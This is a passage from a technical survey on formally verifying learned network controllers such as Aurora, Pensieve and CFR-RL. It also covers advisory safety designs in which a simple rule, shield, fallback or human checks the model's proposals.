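One version of Aurora, a learned congestion controller used in several of these studies, has 48 ReLUs, which gives about 280 trillion patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. A solver can rule out most of them in bulk, but in general this helps only up to a point. Guy Katz and others proved in 2017 that verifying a ReLU neural network is NP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponentially long on the hardest cases. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues wrote in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021) that the best tools of the time could handle tens of thousands of neurons at most, usually for a very narrow range of inputs.

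Much of the time saved comes from working with ranges instead of exact values. If $c$ lies between 0 and 4, then $h_1$ is at most 3 and $h_2$ is at most 2, so $t$ is at most 4 and path 2 carries at most 8. Computing these bounds takes almost no time, but they are too loose to prove the property because they combine the highest value of $h_1$, which occurs at $c=0$, with the highest value of $h_2$, which occurs at $c=4$.

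Cutting the range into three pieces removes the problem. For $c$ from 0 to 2, the second unit is off, $t$ is at most 3 and the load is at most 5. From 2 to 3, $t$ is at most 1.5 and the load is at most 4.5. From 3 to 4, the first unit is off, $t$ is at most 1 and the load is again at most 5, which completes the proof. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual neural-network verification competition from 2021 to 2023, combines this kind of splitting with much tighter bounds.

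A proof bounds the worst case from above, and a search that finds a failure bounds it from below. For $c$ between 0 and 4, the crude range calculation shows that path 2 never carries more than 8 units, and a single test at $c=3$ shows that it can carry 3.5. The true worst case is 5 units. The factor of six that Namyar and colleagues found by search is a lower bound, so the true worst case for the learned system they tested is at least that bad. If a verifier runs out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample, whether the property holds remains unknown.

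### Checking one state at a time

The easiest properties to prove concern a single state. The verifier starts from known values of the controller's inputs and computes how far they can change before the decision changes.

Dethise and colleagues did this for Pensieve, a learned controller for video streaming. Pensieve chooses one of six bitrates for the next piece of a video. It has 25 inputs, including recent download speeds and the amount of video in the viewer's buffer, and about 110,000 trained parameters.

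They examined two states. In the first, the connection speed was constant and the buffer was at its average level, so the right decision was clear. An attacker who controlled every input would have to shift them by 8.1 percent of their ranges to change Pensieve's choice. In the second, a recorded state, Pensieve gave several bitrates a high probability, and a shift of 4.2 percent was enough. An attacker who controlled only the buffer reading would have to shift it by 33.5 percent in the first state and 14 percent in the second. The slowest calculation took about nine minutes, and the others took less than three each.

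They also asked what would happen if some inputs were wrong by any amount. When all the latency measurements could take any value, the solver ran for an hour on the first state without an answer. When only the four most recent could vary, it proved in about seven seconds that the decision would stay the same. Whether a proof is feasible can therefore depend on a modest change in the question.

Other researchers had noticed in tests that Pensieve almost never chose a bitrate of 1,200 kilobits per second, even on connections where that seemed ideal. Dethise and colleagues also proved that if the last four speed measurements were all 1,200 kilobits per second, this bitrate would never be Pensieve's most likely choice, whatever the other inputs were. Pensieve still chooses it occasionally, but only because it picks among the bitrates at random according to their probabilities. Testing alone could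 not have shown that the defect persists for every combination of the other inputs.

### Comparing a controller with itself

To check a controller one state at a time, someone has to choose which states matter. Each state also needs a reference decision to compare against, which is awkward in reinforcement learning because there is no list of correct answers.

Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid both problems by comparing the controller's decisions in two neighboring states, anywhere in a region. Their tool, diffRL, checks properties of the form

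$$\forall x\in X,\;\; l_i\le s_i\le u_i:\quad f\big(\pi(x),\,\pi(x+s)\big)\le d .$$

Here $x$ is any state in the region $X$, $s$ is a small change to it within fixed limits, and $\pi$ gives the controller's decision. The function $f$ measures the unwanted difference between the decisions at $x$ and $x+s$, and $d$ is the largest difference an operator will tolerate. The check that noise has little effect uses $f = |\pi(x)-\pi(x+s)|$. The check that a faster connection never leads to a much lower bitrate uses $f = \pi(x)-\pi(x+s)$, with $s$ raising only the measured speed.

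The solver receives two copies of the neural network whose inputs differ by $s$. For Pensieve, diffRL then divides the problem into pairs of bitrates, such as one copy choosing the highest of the six levels while the other chooses the third-lowest. A drop of three levels or more counts as a violation, so there are six pairs to check. If the solver can rule out every pair, the property holds throughout the region. If any pair is possible, the solver returns two states that produce it.

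The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, a learned controller that divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 of 30 units to 29. Measurement noise could easily change the inputs by that much.

The results for Aurora depended on how much its inputs could vary. Zangooei and colleagues tested three properties, each requiring that a small change in conditions not make Aurora switch from raising its sending rate to lowering it. One property also ruled out the reverse switch. When each input could vary over 70 percent of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full range, two solvers reached the ten-minute limit, and the third, Gurobi, found violations of every property.

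Aurora had nine inputs in this test, so proofs that covered 70 percent of each input's range covered only about 4 percent of the possible combinations by volume ($0.7^9 \approx 0.04$). They left out every combination in which any input is near an extreme, and these are often the unfamiliar conditions for which an operator most wants a proof.

Zangooei and colleagues also found that a smaller model was easier to verify. They trained two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, that earned nearly identical rewards in training. When they checked whether a faster connection could lower the bitrate, the smaller version produced about 45 percent fewer timeouts. An operator who wants proofs therefore has a reason to choose the smallest model that performs well. Longer training reduced the larger version's violations, but not reliably. A few remained at the end, and some queries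 that had been safe at one stage became unsafe later.

No solver was best throughout. For about 60 percent of the answered queries on the larger version of Pensieve, only one of the two solvers that could handle its design found an answer. Gurobi finished every query on the two-layer versions of CMARS but timed out on some for the three-layer versions.

A bad controller can pass these tests. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a controller would satisfy both kinds of property if it ignored its inputs and always gave the same answer. In the example network, a controller that keeps the two-thirds split whatever C does is unaffected by noise in C's traffic, but for the same reason it overloads path 2 when C starts to send.

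### Following the controller over many steps

All these properties concern one decision at a time. In a closed loop, each decision changes the conditions for the next, so a series of individually reasonable decisions can produce a bad result, as the ARPANET's oscillations showed.

Eliyahu and colleagues built a tool called whiRL to check sequences of decisions. To cover $k$ steps, it gives the solver $k$ copies of the neural network, one for each step, and looks for a sequence of states $x_1,\dots,x_k$ that satisfies

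$$I(x_1)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1}T(x_i,x_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}B(x_i).$$

The first part requires the sequence to begin in a permitted starting state. The second requires that each later state can follow from the one before, given the controller's decision. The third requires at least one state to be bad, such as one with an overloaded link. With $k$ copies of $n$ units each, the worst-case number of patterns rises from $2^n$ to $2^{kn}$. For the two-unit controller, five steps would raise it from 4 to 1,024.

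The rule $T$ is a model of the environment that someone has to write. In routing, it must describe how demand changes from one interval to the next and how senders react to congestion. Nobody knows this exactly, so whiRL accepts a rule that permits more than can really happen. A proof is still valid because it covers every real sequence along with some impossible ones, but a counterexample may be a sequence that can't happen. If the rule leaves out something that can happen, the proof no longer applies to the real system.

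Suppose C starts with at most 2 units and can add at most 1 in each interval. Over the first three intervals, C's traffic can reach 4 and path 2 stays within capacity. In the fourth, it can reach 5 and path 2 overloads. A check of only the first three intervals ($k=3$) would miss the overload. This method, called bounded model checking, can find failures within a fixed number of steps but cannot rule out later ones.

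Ruling out failure at every later step takes induction. Suppose now that C's senders stop adding traffic whenever path 2 is more than 70 percent full (a load above 3.5). If C is sending 3 units or fewer, the load is at most 3.5 and C can grow to at most 4. If C is sending between 3 and 4, the load is above 3.5 and C cannot grow. So if C's traffic is at most 4 in one interval, it is at most 4 in the next, and path 2 never overloads. The controller has not changed, and the guarantee depends entirely on the new assumption about C's senders.

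Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a form of induction to whiRL. For a property such as "the controller eventually raises its rate", the new version looks for $k$ consecutive steps without a raise, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, the controller can never go that long without one. If a sequence does exist, the tool tries a larger $k$. These are some of the properties it proved:

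| Controller | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (congestion control) | If conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises its sending rate | A few seconds |
| Aurora | If it keeps sending at least twice as fast as packets arrive, it eventually lowers its rate | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve (video streaming) | After slow downloads with little video buffered, it does not choose the highest resolution | About 20 minutes |
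| DeepRM (job scheduling) | If all queued jobs are identical, it prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the machines are | A few seconds |

The two Aurora proofs needed $k=2$ and $k=5$, and the difference in time shows how quickly extra copies of the neural network increase the work, even when it has 48 ReLUs. A guarantee that Aurora will eventually raise its rate is also weak. The original whiRL had found that Aurora could lower its rate at the next step when conditions were excellent. Amir and colleagues therefore could not prove that this never happens, but within seconds their tool found a limit on the size of the mistaken reduction. An operator may find that limit more useful than the guarantee of an eventual increase.

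The Pensieve proof assumes that all recent pieces of video took equally long to download, and it covers only download times from 4 to 15 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. It doesn't cover a connection whose speed fluctuates.

The original tool had found cases in which DeepRM tried to start a job when no processors or memory were free. The new proof showed that this defect was typical, because when the queue held identical jobs, the controller preferred to start the second one however many resources were in use.

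Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora to about the same average reward and found that they failed in different ways on unfamiliar inputs. Some copies' failures depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements, and others' depended on the measurements' absolute size. A proof about one copy would therefore not carry over to another, or to the same controller after retraining.

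### Building the property into training

When verification fails, the operator has a counterexample but no better controller. Retraining from scratch may produce another that fails the same test. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this by running the verifier during training, in a method they first called *C3* and later renamed Canopy.

They applied it to Orca, a congestion controller that adjusts the output of a standard one, TCP Cubic. Cubic calculates a limit on the data in transit, and Orca's neural network multiplies that limit by $2^{2a}$, where $a$ lies between −1 and 1, so it can cut the limit to a quarter or quadruple it. Adjustments within this range can hurt performance. In one test, random errors of up to 5 percent in the measured delay left Orca using far less of the link's capacity than it could have. In another, with no added errors, Cubic set the limit above 100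 packets on a link with short queues, and Orca repeatedly cut it to fewer than 50.

Canopy measures how badly a controller fails verification, because an untrained controller fails nearly always and a plain pass or fail would not show which changes help. At each training step, the verifier takes a range of inputs and computes a range certain to contain all the resulting outputs, using the same kind of calculation that gave the load limit of 8 for path 2. The distance between that range and the permitted one becomes part of the reward. In the routing example, the computed limit is 8 and the permitted load is 5, so the distance is 3. Halving the weight of the faulty second unit would lower the computed limit to 7.5 and the distance to 2.5, so training would favor that change even though the controller would still fail the test.

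Yang and colleagues report that a controller trained this way for good performance had up to 78 percent less 95th-percentile queuing delay than Orca, with similar link utilization. A second controller, trained for robustness, tolerated worst-case noise much better than Orca. The reward encourages the property but does not enforce it. Yang and colleagues say the proofs for the finished controllers cover large parts of the input space, but not all of it.

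### What makes routing harder

Routing controllers have many more inputs and outputs than the controllers in these studies. Aurora had 9 or 30 inputs and Pensieve had 25. DOTE, a routing controller, takes in the last 12 demand matrices, or about 1,300 numbers on the 11-node Abilene network and about 120,000 on a 100-node network. Pensieve and CMARS choose from at most 30 actions, which diffRL checks in pairs, whereas a routing controller outputs a split ratio for every path.

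The constraints are also harder to verify. Nearly all verifiers accept only constraints made of straight-line pieces. The two-unit example met this requirement because A's demand was fixed at 9 and the controller output an amount of traffic. If A's demand can vary and the controller outputs a ratio, the load is the product of two unknowns, which is not linear. (Checking one proposed set of ratios against one known demand matrix takes only arithmetic.) Geminet's softmin function, which turns path scores into split ratios, also contains exponentials. The verifier can ignore a similar function in Pensieve because the order of the scores is enough to determine which bitrate ranks highest. It can't ignore softmin in routing because the load depends on the ratios themselves.

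Researchers sometimes get around such obstacles by verifying a slightly different controller. Dethise and colleagues did this for RL-Cache, a learned controller that decides which files to store close to users. They replaced a curved function with a straight-line approximation and acknowledged that this weakened the guarantee. Zangooei and colleagues used a retrained version of Aurora with ReLUs in place of its original curved units. The proofs apply to these substitutes, and extending them to the original controllers requires a further argument.

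Verification is harder when the network's layout can change. For one fixed layout, a verifier can treat a graph neural network as an ordinary neural network by writing out a copy of each module for every link and path in every round. But controllers such as HARP are attractive because they also work on layouts they were not trained on, and an operator would want a proof for those too. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2023), by Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange, shows that this is impossible in general. If a graph neural network gives one output for a whole graph, and the graphs can be of any size, no algorithm can always decide whether some graph leads to a given kind of output. Verification is possible when the outputs concern single nodes and the number of links per node is limited. HARP does not clearly fit this case, because it uses the MLU,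 a figure for the whole network, in the calculation for every path. An operator could still verify a finite list of layouts one by one.

Finally, the most natural property for a routing controller is that it stays close to the optimum for every demand matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLU}(\pi(D),D)\;\le\;1.1\,\min_x \mathrm{MLU}(x,D)\quad\text{for all } D .$$

The right-hand side is an optimization problem whose answer changes with $D$. A verifier can handle this by searching simultaneously for a demand matrix and a set of routes that beats the controller's by more than the permitted margin. In the two-unit example, when C sends 4 units, the controller fills path 2 and the MLU is 1. Routes that sent only a third of a unit of A's traffic over path 2 would achieve an MLU of 0.87. The controller therefore never overloads a link for $c$ up to 4, but it is not always within 10 percent of the optimum. The drawback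 of searching for routes as well as demands is an extra unknown for every path in the network.

That formula assumes that the controller receives the demand as input, but DOTE has to choose its routes before the demand arrives. If the next demand matrix could be anything, no controller could stay close to the optimum. A fair comparison would be with the best routes available under the same uncertainty. A counterexample would then need alternative routes whose worst result over all possible next demands is clearly better than the controller's worst result. Verifiers of the kind used in these studies check only whether some set of values exists, so their queries can't directly express a condition that has to hold for every possible demand.

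### Verifying fixed routing rules

Proofs about conventional routing have reached far larger networks. Conventional routers tell each other which destinations they can reach, and each router picks the best route by explicit rules the operator has configured. *ACORN* (Raghunathan, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) verifies properties of such configurations, mainly that traffic from one router can reach another.

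ACORN gains much of its speed by leaving out detail. Its simplest version lets every router choose any route that the operator's policies allow, without working out which route each router will prefer. If the destination is reachable whatever the routers choose, it is reachable in the real network, since the real choices are among those covered. A failed check may depend on a choice that no router would really make, so the operator can repeat the check with more of the selection rules included. The simplest version was enough for 96 percent of the test cases, and a more detailed one verified the rest.

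On synthetic data-center networks with a regular layout, ACORN, a tool by Raghunathan and colleagues, proved reachability for about 37,000 routers within an hour on a laptop. Comparing this result with those for learned controllers needs care, because both the system and the property ACORN checks are easier to verify. Reachability means only that traffic has a route to its destination, even if that route is badly congested. ACORN also covers only the stable state that routers settle into, so it can miss problems that arise while they are still updating their routes. Its underlying method can represent specified failures, but the tool did not yet model them.

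Congestion is also much easier to bound under a fixed routing rule. If every demand always follows the same path, the load on a link is the sum of the demands whose paths cross it, with no on-off units or products of unknowns. In the example network, suppose A sends at most 9 units and C at most 5. Shortest-path routing then puts at most 9 units on path 1, which can carry 10, and at most 5 on path 2, which can carry 5. This proves that neither path overloads for any demands in that range, whereas the two-unit controller can overload path 2 by 30 percent within the same range. By the same calculation, shortest-path routing can overload path 1 once A can send more than 10 units.

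## What does it mean for the model to advise and a simple rule to decide?

Checking one routing decision is far easier than verifying the controller that made it. If C is sending 3 units over path 2 and a learned controller proposes adding 3 of A's, a program can detect the overload by adding the two amounts. The check doesn't depend on how the neural network arrived at the proposal or what the network would do with other traffic.

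Advisory designs use this difference by having the model propose and a deterministic component decide what the network does. Operators then have to trust that component, the measurements it uses and the fallback rule, instead of the model.

An advisory design suits the way operators already work. Network management still relies on procedures that engineers fix in advance, with safety margins, as François (2026) reports in *Research Challenges in Coupling Artificial Intelligence and Network Management*, a draft from an internet research group. Most proposals to use AI remain prototypes. The draft suggests adding safeguards that discard or correct bad outputs.

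### Switching between a complex controller and a simple one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A high-performance controller normally runs the system, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers can verify thoroughly as a backup. A decision module selects which controller's command reaches the machine. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated flight-control software and a backup based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747.

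The decision module depends on a set of recoverable states, $R$. These are the states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. If $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the high-performance controller's command and $w$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, the module accepts the command only when

$$f(x,u,w)\in R\quad\text{for every } w\in W .$$

Here $f$ gives the next state and $W$ contains every disturbance the engineers have allowed for. If the condition fails, the baseline controller takes over. A system that starts in $R$ never leaves it, because accepted commands and the baseline controller both keep it there. This holds for any high-performance controller, including a neural network, as long as $f$ and $W$ describe the real system.

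For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second and braking at 5 meters per second squared needs 40 meters to stop. If an obstacle is 50 meters ahead, the car can continue for another tenth of a second, covering 2 meters, and still stop in time. If the obstacle is 41 meters ahead, it can't, so the decision module has to brake immediately.

Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022), in *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, built a similar system for a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. A neural network works the throttle, a conventional controller works the brakes, and an emergency-braking rule chooses between them, braking when it calculates that a collision would otherwise happen. Hard braking makes the ride slower and less comfortable, so training penalizes the neural network whenever it triggers emergency braking, to make these interventions rare.

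### Why a network has no obvious recoverable state

A stopped car is usually safe, but a network has no equivalent safe state. Dropping all traffic would clear every link, but it would be the outage operators want to avoid.

Switching to the shortest-path fallback isn't always safe either. When A has 12 units to send and C has none, the learned controller's two-thirds split overloads nothing, but a decision module that switched to the fallback would overload path 1.

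An operator can work out when the fallback is safe, here when A sends at most 10 units and C at most 5. Simplex also needs a way to keep the system inside its set of recoverable states, which here would be the demands within those limits. A car's decision module can stay inside its set by braking early enough. Demand on a network depends mainly on its users, so no choice of routes can stop A from going from 9 units to 12. The operator would have to limit what each site may send, or buy enough capacity that demand never leaves the set.

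Networks also recover from errors more easily than cars do. A router can send the next packet over a different path, and a congested link returns to normal once its queue empties. A brief overload may therefore be acceptable if it is rare enough.

### Filtering one decision at a time

A shield replaces individual decisions rather than the whole controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The shield checks the model's chosen action against a list of actions allowed in the current state. If the action is on the list, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an allowed one, and the model goes on to make the next decision. In another version, the model receives the list before it chooses.

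In the example network, a shield could allow any split that keeps both paths within capacity. With C sending 3 units, it would reject a proposal to put 3 of A's units on path 2. The shield prevents the overload but doesn't optimize the routing, so the resulting MLU depends on which split it substitutes. Moving only the excess would leave 2 of A's units on path 2 and fill it, for an MLU of 1. Sending all of A's traffic over path 1 would give 0.9, and the optimum is 0.8.

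*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes two strong guarantees of classical shields: a system that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, and the shield never blocks a controller that is already safe. Both guarantees hold only within the shield's model of the environment. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are mathematical models of decisions whose results are partly random.)

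For routing, a realistic model has to include sudden changes in demand. If C could send anything up to 5 units in the next interval, a classical shield has to keep all of A's traffic off path 2. The neural network then has no influence, and A reverts to shortest-path routing even when C sends nothing. Heck and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that a classical shield blocks any action that might lead to a bad state, however unlikely, and so may block most actions.

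An operator could instead accept a small probability of overload. One existing type of shield blocks an action if it makes the probability of a bad state more than a chosen factor above the lowest achievable probability. This is practical, but it doesn't limit the total risk, because the risks of several allowed actions can add up to more than the operator accepts.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with some acceptable controllers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether traffic surges in the north or the south of a network. In either case, the controller can choose cautious routes or risky ones, which are certain to overload a link. The operator accepts an overload probability of up to one half.

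A controller that takes the risk only in the north or only in the south is acceptable, but one that takes it in both places overloads a link every time. The shield observes only the surge that occurs. If it allows the risk in both places, it fails to block the unacceptable controller, and if it forbids the risk in either place, it interferes with an acceptable one. Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that determine which risks to allow. These shields keep to the limit and block less as they process more records of past decisions, but they can need a very large number of records.

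### Restricting the choice in advance

A design can also limit the model before it makes a decision, by giving it only acceptable options. Traffic engineering often works this way. SMORE, a semi-oblivious routing system built by Praveen Kumar and colleagues (2018), computes a varied set of paths without using current demand, installs them in the network, and adjusts only the split ratios as demand changes. SMORE uses an optimizer for this last step, while DOTE and Teal use a neural network.

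Every installed path runs from its source to its destination without a loop, and the controller's last step turns the neural network's outputs into valid split ratios for those paths. So whatever numbers the neural network produces, it can't send traffic in a loop or to the wrong place. An operator can confirm this without examining the neural network, and it remains true after retraining.

Freedom from loops and the reachability of every destination are hard properties, meaning they either hold or fail regardless of how much traffic there is. An operator can ensure both by restricting the model's choices, as long as the installed paths are working. If a link shared by all of A's paths fails, no split ratios can deliver A's traffic.

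Low congestion is a soft property. It comes in degrees and depends on demand, so a list of permitted paths can't guarantee it. Suppose the operator also forbids the model to put more than a third of A's traffic on path 2. If A sends 9 units and C sends 3, path 2 can still receive 6 units, which overloads it. If C can send 5 units, the only safe share of A's traffic on path 2 is zero, which leaves the model nothing to decide.

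When the paths are fixed, the best routes may need one that isn't installed. Without path 2, for example, A could not achieve an MLU below 0.9. Kumar and colleagues report near-optimal performance across many network layouts, which suggests that limiting routing to a well-chosen set of paths reduces performance only slightly.

### Letting the model choose which demands to move

*CFR-RL* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives the model a narrower job. By default, all traffic follows equal-cost multipath. At each update, a neural network receives the demand matrix and selects a tenth of the demands. A linear program then finds the best routes for those demands, treating the other traffic as a fixed load on the links.

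Zhang and colleagues move only a few demands because moving traffic can cause packets to get lost or arrive out of order, and senders may respond by slowing down. Choosing which demands to move is hard because there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 out of 100. The model learns to choose through reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 divided by the maximum link utilization (MLU) that the linear program achieves with the selected demands.

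A linear program, rather than the model, chooses the routes because it can do so optimally for a small number of demands. Zhang and colleagues also note that reinforcement learning is slow and ineffective when it must output many split ratios, a problem Valadarsky and colleagues also had.

This division of work limits the harm a bad selection can do. The linear program can always keep the selected demands on their default routes, so its solution can't have a noticeably higher MLU than leaving everything in place. (It could be slightly higher because the objective includes a very small term that discourages long detours.) In the example, suppose equal-cost multipath divides A's traffic evenly, which gives an MLU of 0.9. The linear program lowers the MLU to 0.6 if the model selects A's demand, but the MLU stays at 0.9 if the model selects C's demand, which is zero.

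The limit would hold even for a neural network with random weights. The hard properties don't depend on the model either, since the linear program's constraints require every moved demand to reach its destination in full. But the limit applies only to the demand matrix that the linear program receives, so a sudden change in demand could make the new routes worse than the default ones.

Zhang and colleagues simulated CFR-RL on four networks with up to 49 nodes and compared it with a simple rule that selects the largest demands on the most congested links. The second column below shows how much closer CFR-RL came to the optimal MLU than the rule did, on average.

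| Network | Improvement over the simple rule | Traffic moved by CFR-RL | Traffic moved by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 7.4% | 21.3% | 32.7% |
| EBONE | 12.2% | 11.2% | 25.9% |
| Sprintlink | 1.3% | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| Tiscali | 3.5% | 11.2% | 24.5% |

On Abilene, CFR-RL also did 32.8 percent better than equal-cost multipath alone. Only Abilene had recorded traffic. For the other networks, the last two columns come from synthetic traffic in which some demands are much larger than others. When the demands were more even, the simple rule moved only 12 to 14 percent of the traffic and CFR-RL moved about 10 percent. On Sprintlink and Tiscali, CFR-RL's benefit therefore comes mostly from moving less traffic, and how large it is depends on how uneven the demands are.

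The main test on Abilene was fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues drew the training and test matrices at random from the same week of traffic, recorded at five-minute intervals, so most test matrices came within minutes of a training matrix. In a harder test, they trained CFR-RL on one week and tested it on the next. Its MLU was generally within about 5 percent of the optimum, but it did worse on several matrices from one day. They suggest that this traffic was unlike the previous week's, or that moving a tenth of the demands wasn't enough. CFR-RL still did better than the other methods on those matrices.

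### Recommending changes for approval

Cisco sells predictive routing to companies whose offices can reach the internet over several connections. A model forecasts when a connection will become too poor for an application such as voice calls, so that traffic can move to another one beforehand. The Cisco white paper *Reactive versus Predictive Networks* (Vasseur, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes the older reactive routing as a fail-safe. If the model misses a problem, the reactive system detects it and reroutes the traffic, usually after several minutes of poor quality.

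Because the fail-safe handles missed problems, Cisco's engineers could tune the model to avoid false alarms. They favored precision, the share of predicted failures that happen, over recall, the share of failures that the model predicts. On 11 company networks with more than 108,000 paths, the model predicted 15 percent of application failures. It predicted 2 percent of failures on paths that rarely had problems, and over 44 percent on a group of paths where problems followed a regular pattern.

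Vasseur and colleagues claim that every change the model prompts will help, but they give no measured precision to support this. By contrast, *Safety Net Engine for Machine Learning-Based Network Automation* (2022), a patent application that uses Cisco equipment in its examples, describes a predictive routing engine for which up to 10 percent of decisions could make users' experience worse if nothing limited the engine.

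A person can serve as the check. *Applying WAN Insights Recommendations*, a manual from Cisco's network-monitoring subsidiary ThousandEyes, describes how an administrator requests a recommended change in one program and then applies it in another. Each recommendation comes with a capacity check based on peak traffic. The software withdraws a recommendation if the conditions behind it no longer hold, according to ThousandEyes' *Life of a Recommendation*.

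Human approval is practical here because the recommendations change slowly. They use data from the past seven days, and an example in ThousandEyes' *WAN Insights Introductory Tour, Part 1* was 224 days old. A traffic-engineering controller that updates every five minutes makes 288 network-wide decisions a day, far too many for a person to review.

Cisco's descriptions differ on how much people decide. Cisco says in a blog post that operators select which recommended changes to apply, but says in an FAQ that the product can also take corrective action automatically.

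If changes are automatic, a program has to check them. In the safety net application, one component tracks how many route changes the engine makes and how long they last. Another measures the effects, such as lost packets. If the engine breaks the operator's policy, the safety net disables the engine for part or all of the network. The operator can choose how much risk to accept. A low-risk profile might limit harmful changes to 2 percent and reconfiguration to 5 routers, while a high-risk one might allow 10 percent and 250 routers.

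Under this arrangement, the engine decides every route until the safety net stops it, so some harm may already have happened by then. The components that look for abnormal or harmful behavior may also use machine learning.

A later Cisco patent, *Progressive automation with predictive application network analytics* (Vasseur, Mermoud and colleagues, 2023), goes further in this direction. A learned classifier checks whether a proposed route change would violate policy, and a score based on the classifier's performance helps determine whether the change goes ahead. Because a trained model takes part in the final decision, the design isn't strictly advisory. The classifier may catch many mistakes, but it is as hard to verify as a learned controller. Neither patent document is evidence that a product works this way.

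When a language model writes router configurations, a stricter check is possible because a verifier can analyze the configuration file before any router uses it. Rajdeep Mondal and colleagues tried this in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023). On its own, GPT-4 wrote promising drafts with serious errors. The researchers ran verifiers on the drafts and returned the errors to GPT-4 for correction, with some human help, until the configurations passed.

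The check catches only violations of the properties it covers. A configuration can pass a reachability test and still open a private server to the public if nobody wrote a rule against that. François gives a similar example of an AI system that changes a network's filtering tables and breaks its access policy. The draft also recommends making changes in small steps, watching for unexpected effects and being ready to undo the changes.

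### Does a permissive rule leave the model in charge?

A rule that accepts nearly every proposal arguably leaves the decision to the model. For example, everything DOTE can output satisfies the requirement that split ratios add up to 1, and the neural network still determines how congested each link is.

A rule's authority is better judged by what could happen if the model made the worst possible proposals than by how often the rule intervenes. A classical shield does nothing while the controller is safe, but its guarantee is just as strong as if it intervened every minute. A rule that rejects one proposal in 10,000 can prevent every overload if that proposal is the only one that would have caused one.

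DOTE's worst proposals could overload links but couldn't create loops, so the objection holds for congestion but not for reachability. CFR-RL's worst selection leaves the MLU about the same as equal-cost multipath would, for the demand matrix in use. With the safety net engine, the model can do harm until the monitoring detects the harm.

A rule can also be strict about congestion without solving the routing problem itself. Give each link $e$ a price $w_e$ that isn't negative, and scale the prices so that $\sum_e c_e w_e=1$, where $c_e$ is the link's capacity. Every possible routing then satisfies

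$$\mathrm{MLU}\;\ge\;\sum_{s,t} D_{st}\,\min_{p\in P_{st}}\sum_{e\in p} w_e .$$

The right-hand side is the weighted sum of link traffic when every demand takes its lowest-weight path, so no routing can have a smaller sum. A routing's sum also can't exceed its MLU, because each link carries at most the MLU times its capacity, and the capacities multiplied by the link weights add up to 1.

In the example, a price of 1/15 on both paths satisfies the scaling condition, since $10/15+5/15=1$. When A sends 9 units and C sends 3, the bound is 12/15, or 0.8. The trained split has an MLU of 1.2, which is 50 percent above the bound, so a rule that allows a 10 percent margin would reject it.

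The model could also supply the prices, much as Geminet computes congestion scores for links. Bad prices can only lower the bound, which makes the rule reject more proposals, so they can't cause it to accept bad routes. The check still covers only the demand matrix used in the calculation, so it can't prevent the overload that occurs when C suddenly starts to send.

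## How does the system decide when to stop following the model?

Advisory designs can include a trigger, a test that determines when the system stops following the model and switches to the fallback rule. A trigger is useful because checking a proposal against the latest demand matrix doesn't help if the matrix is wrong or demand is about to change.

A trigger can miss a bad decision, or raise a false alarm and replace good routes with worse ones. In the example network, the trained controller puts two thirds of A's traffic on path 1, and the shortest-path fallback puts all of it there. The table shows what happens after two changes in demand.

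| Change in demand | MLU if the system follows the model | MLU if it falls back |
|---|---|---|
| A rises from 9 to 12 units, C stays silent | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| A stays at 9 units, C starts sending 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Both changes put the demand matrix equally far from the training data, so a trigger based only on that distance would prevent an overload in one case and cause one in the other.

### Signs that a model may be unreliable

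Simplex's decision module can calculate whether a car will still be able to stop. Nobody can predict network demand that precisely, so fallback triggers for learned network controllers rely on indirect signs.

One sign is an unfamiliar input. The trigger compares recent measurements with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The alarm can come before the model makes a bad decision, but a model may also handle an unfamiliar input well, as it does when A's traffic rises to 12.

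Another sign is disagreement among copies of the controller that engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. The copies should agree wherever the data determines the answer, but elsewhere their answers depend partly on the starting weights. For example, if C sent nothing during training, the copies may well propose different splits when it starts sending.

Agreement between copies is weaker evidence, because they can all make the same mistake. Some training methods steadily shrink any weight that the data doesn't support. Copies trained this way would all ignore C and propose the two-thirds split, so the trigger wouldn't fire while path 2 overloaded.

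Copies can also disagree when nothing is wrong. For example, they may send the same demand over different paths that are equally good. A trigger can avoid this false alarm by comparing the copies' value estimates, which predict how well the controller will do from its current state onward. These estimates should be about the same for both copies.

The most direct sign is poor measured performance, such as lost packets or a high MLU. It can reveal harm from any cause, but only after the harm has begun. Performance can also be poor because of conditions that no controller could handle. If A sends 16 units and C sends none, the lowest possible MLU is 1.07, and the trained split achieves it. A rule that falls back whenever the MLU exceeds 1 would raise it to 1.6. Using regret, the gap between what a controller achieved and the best achievable under the same conditions, avoids rejecting the model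 in such cases. In routing, an operator can calculate regret afterward with a linear program.

### A comparison in video streaming

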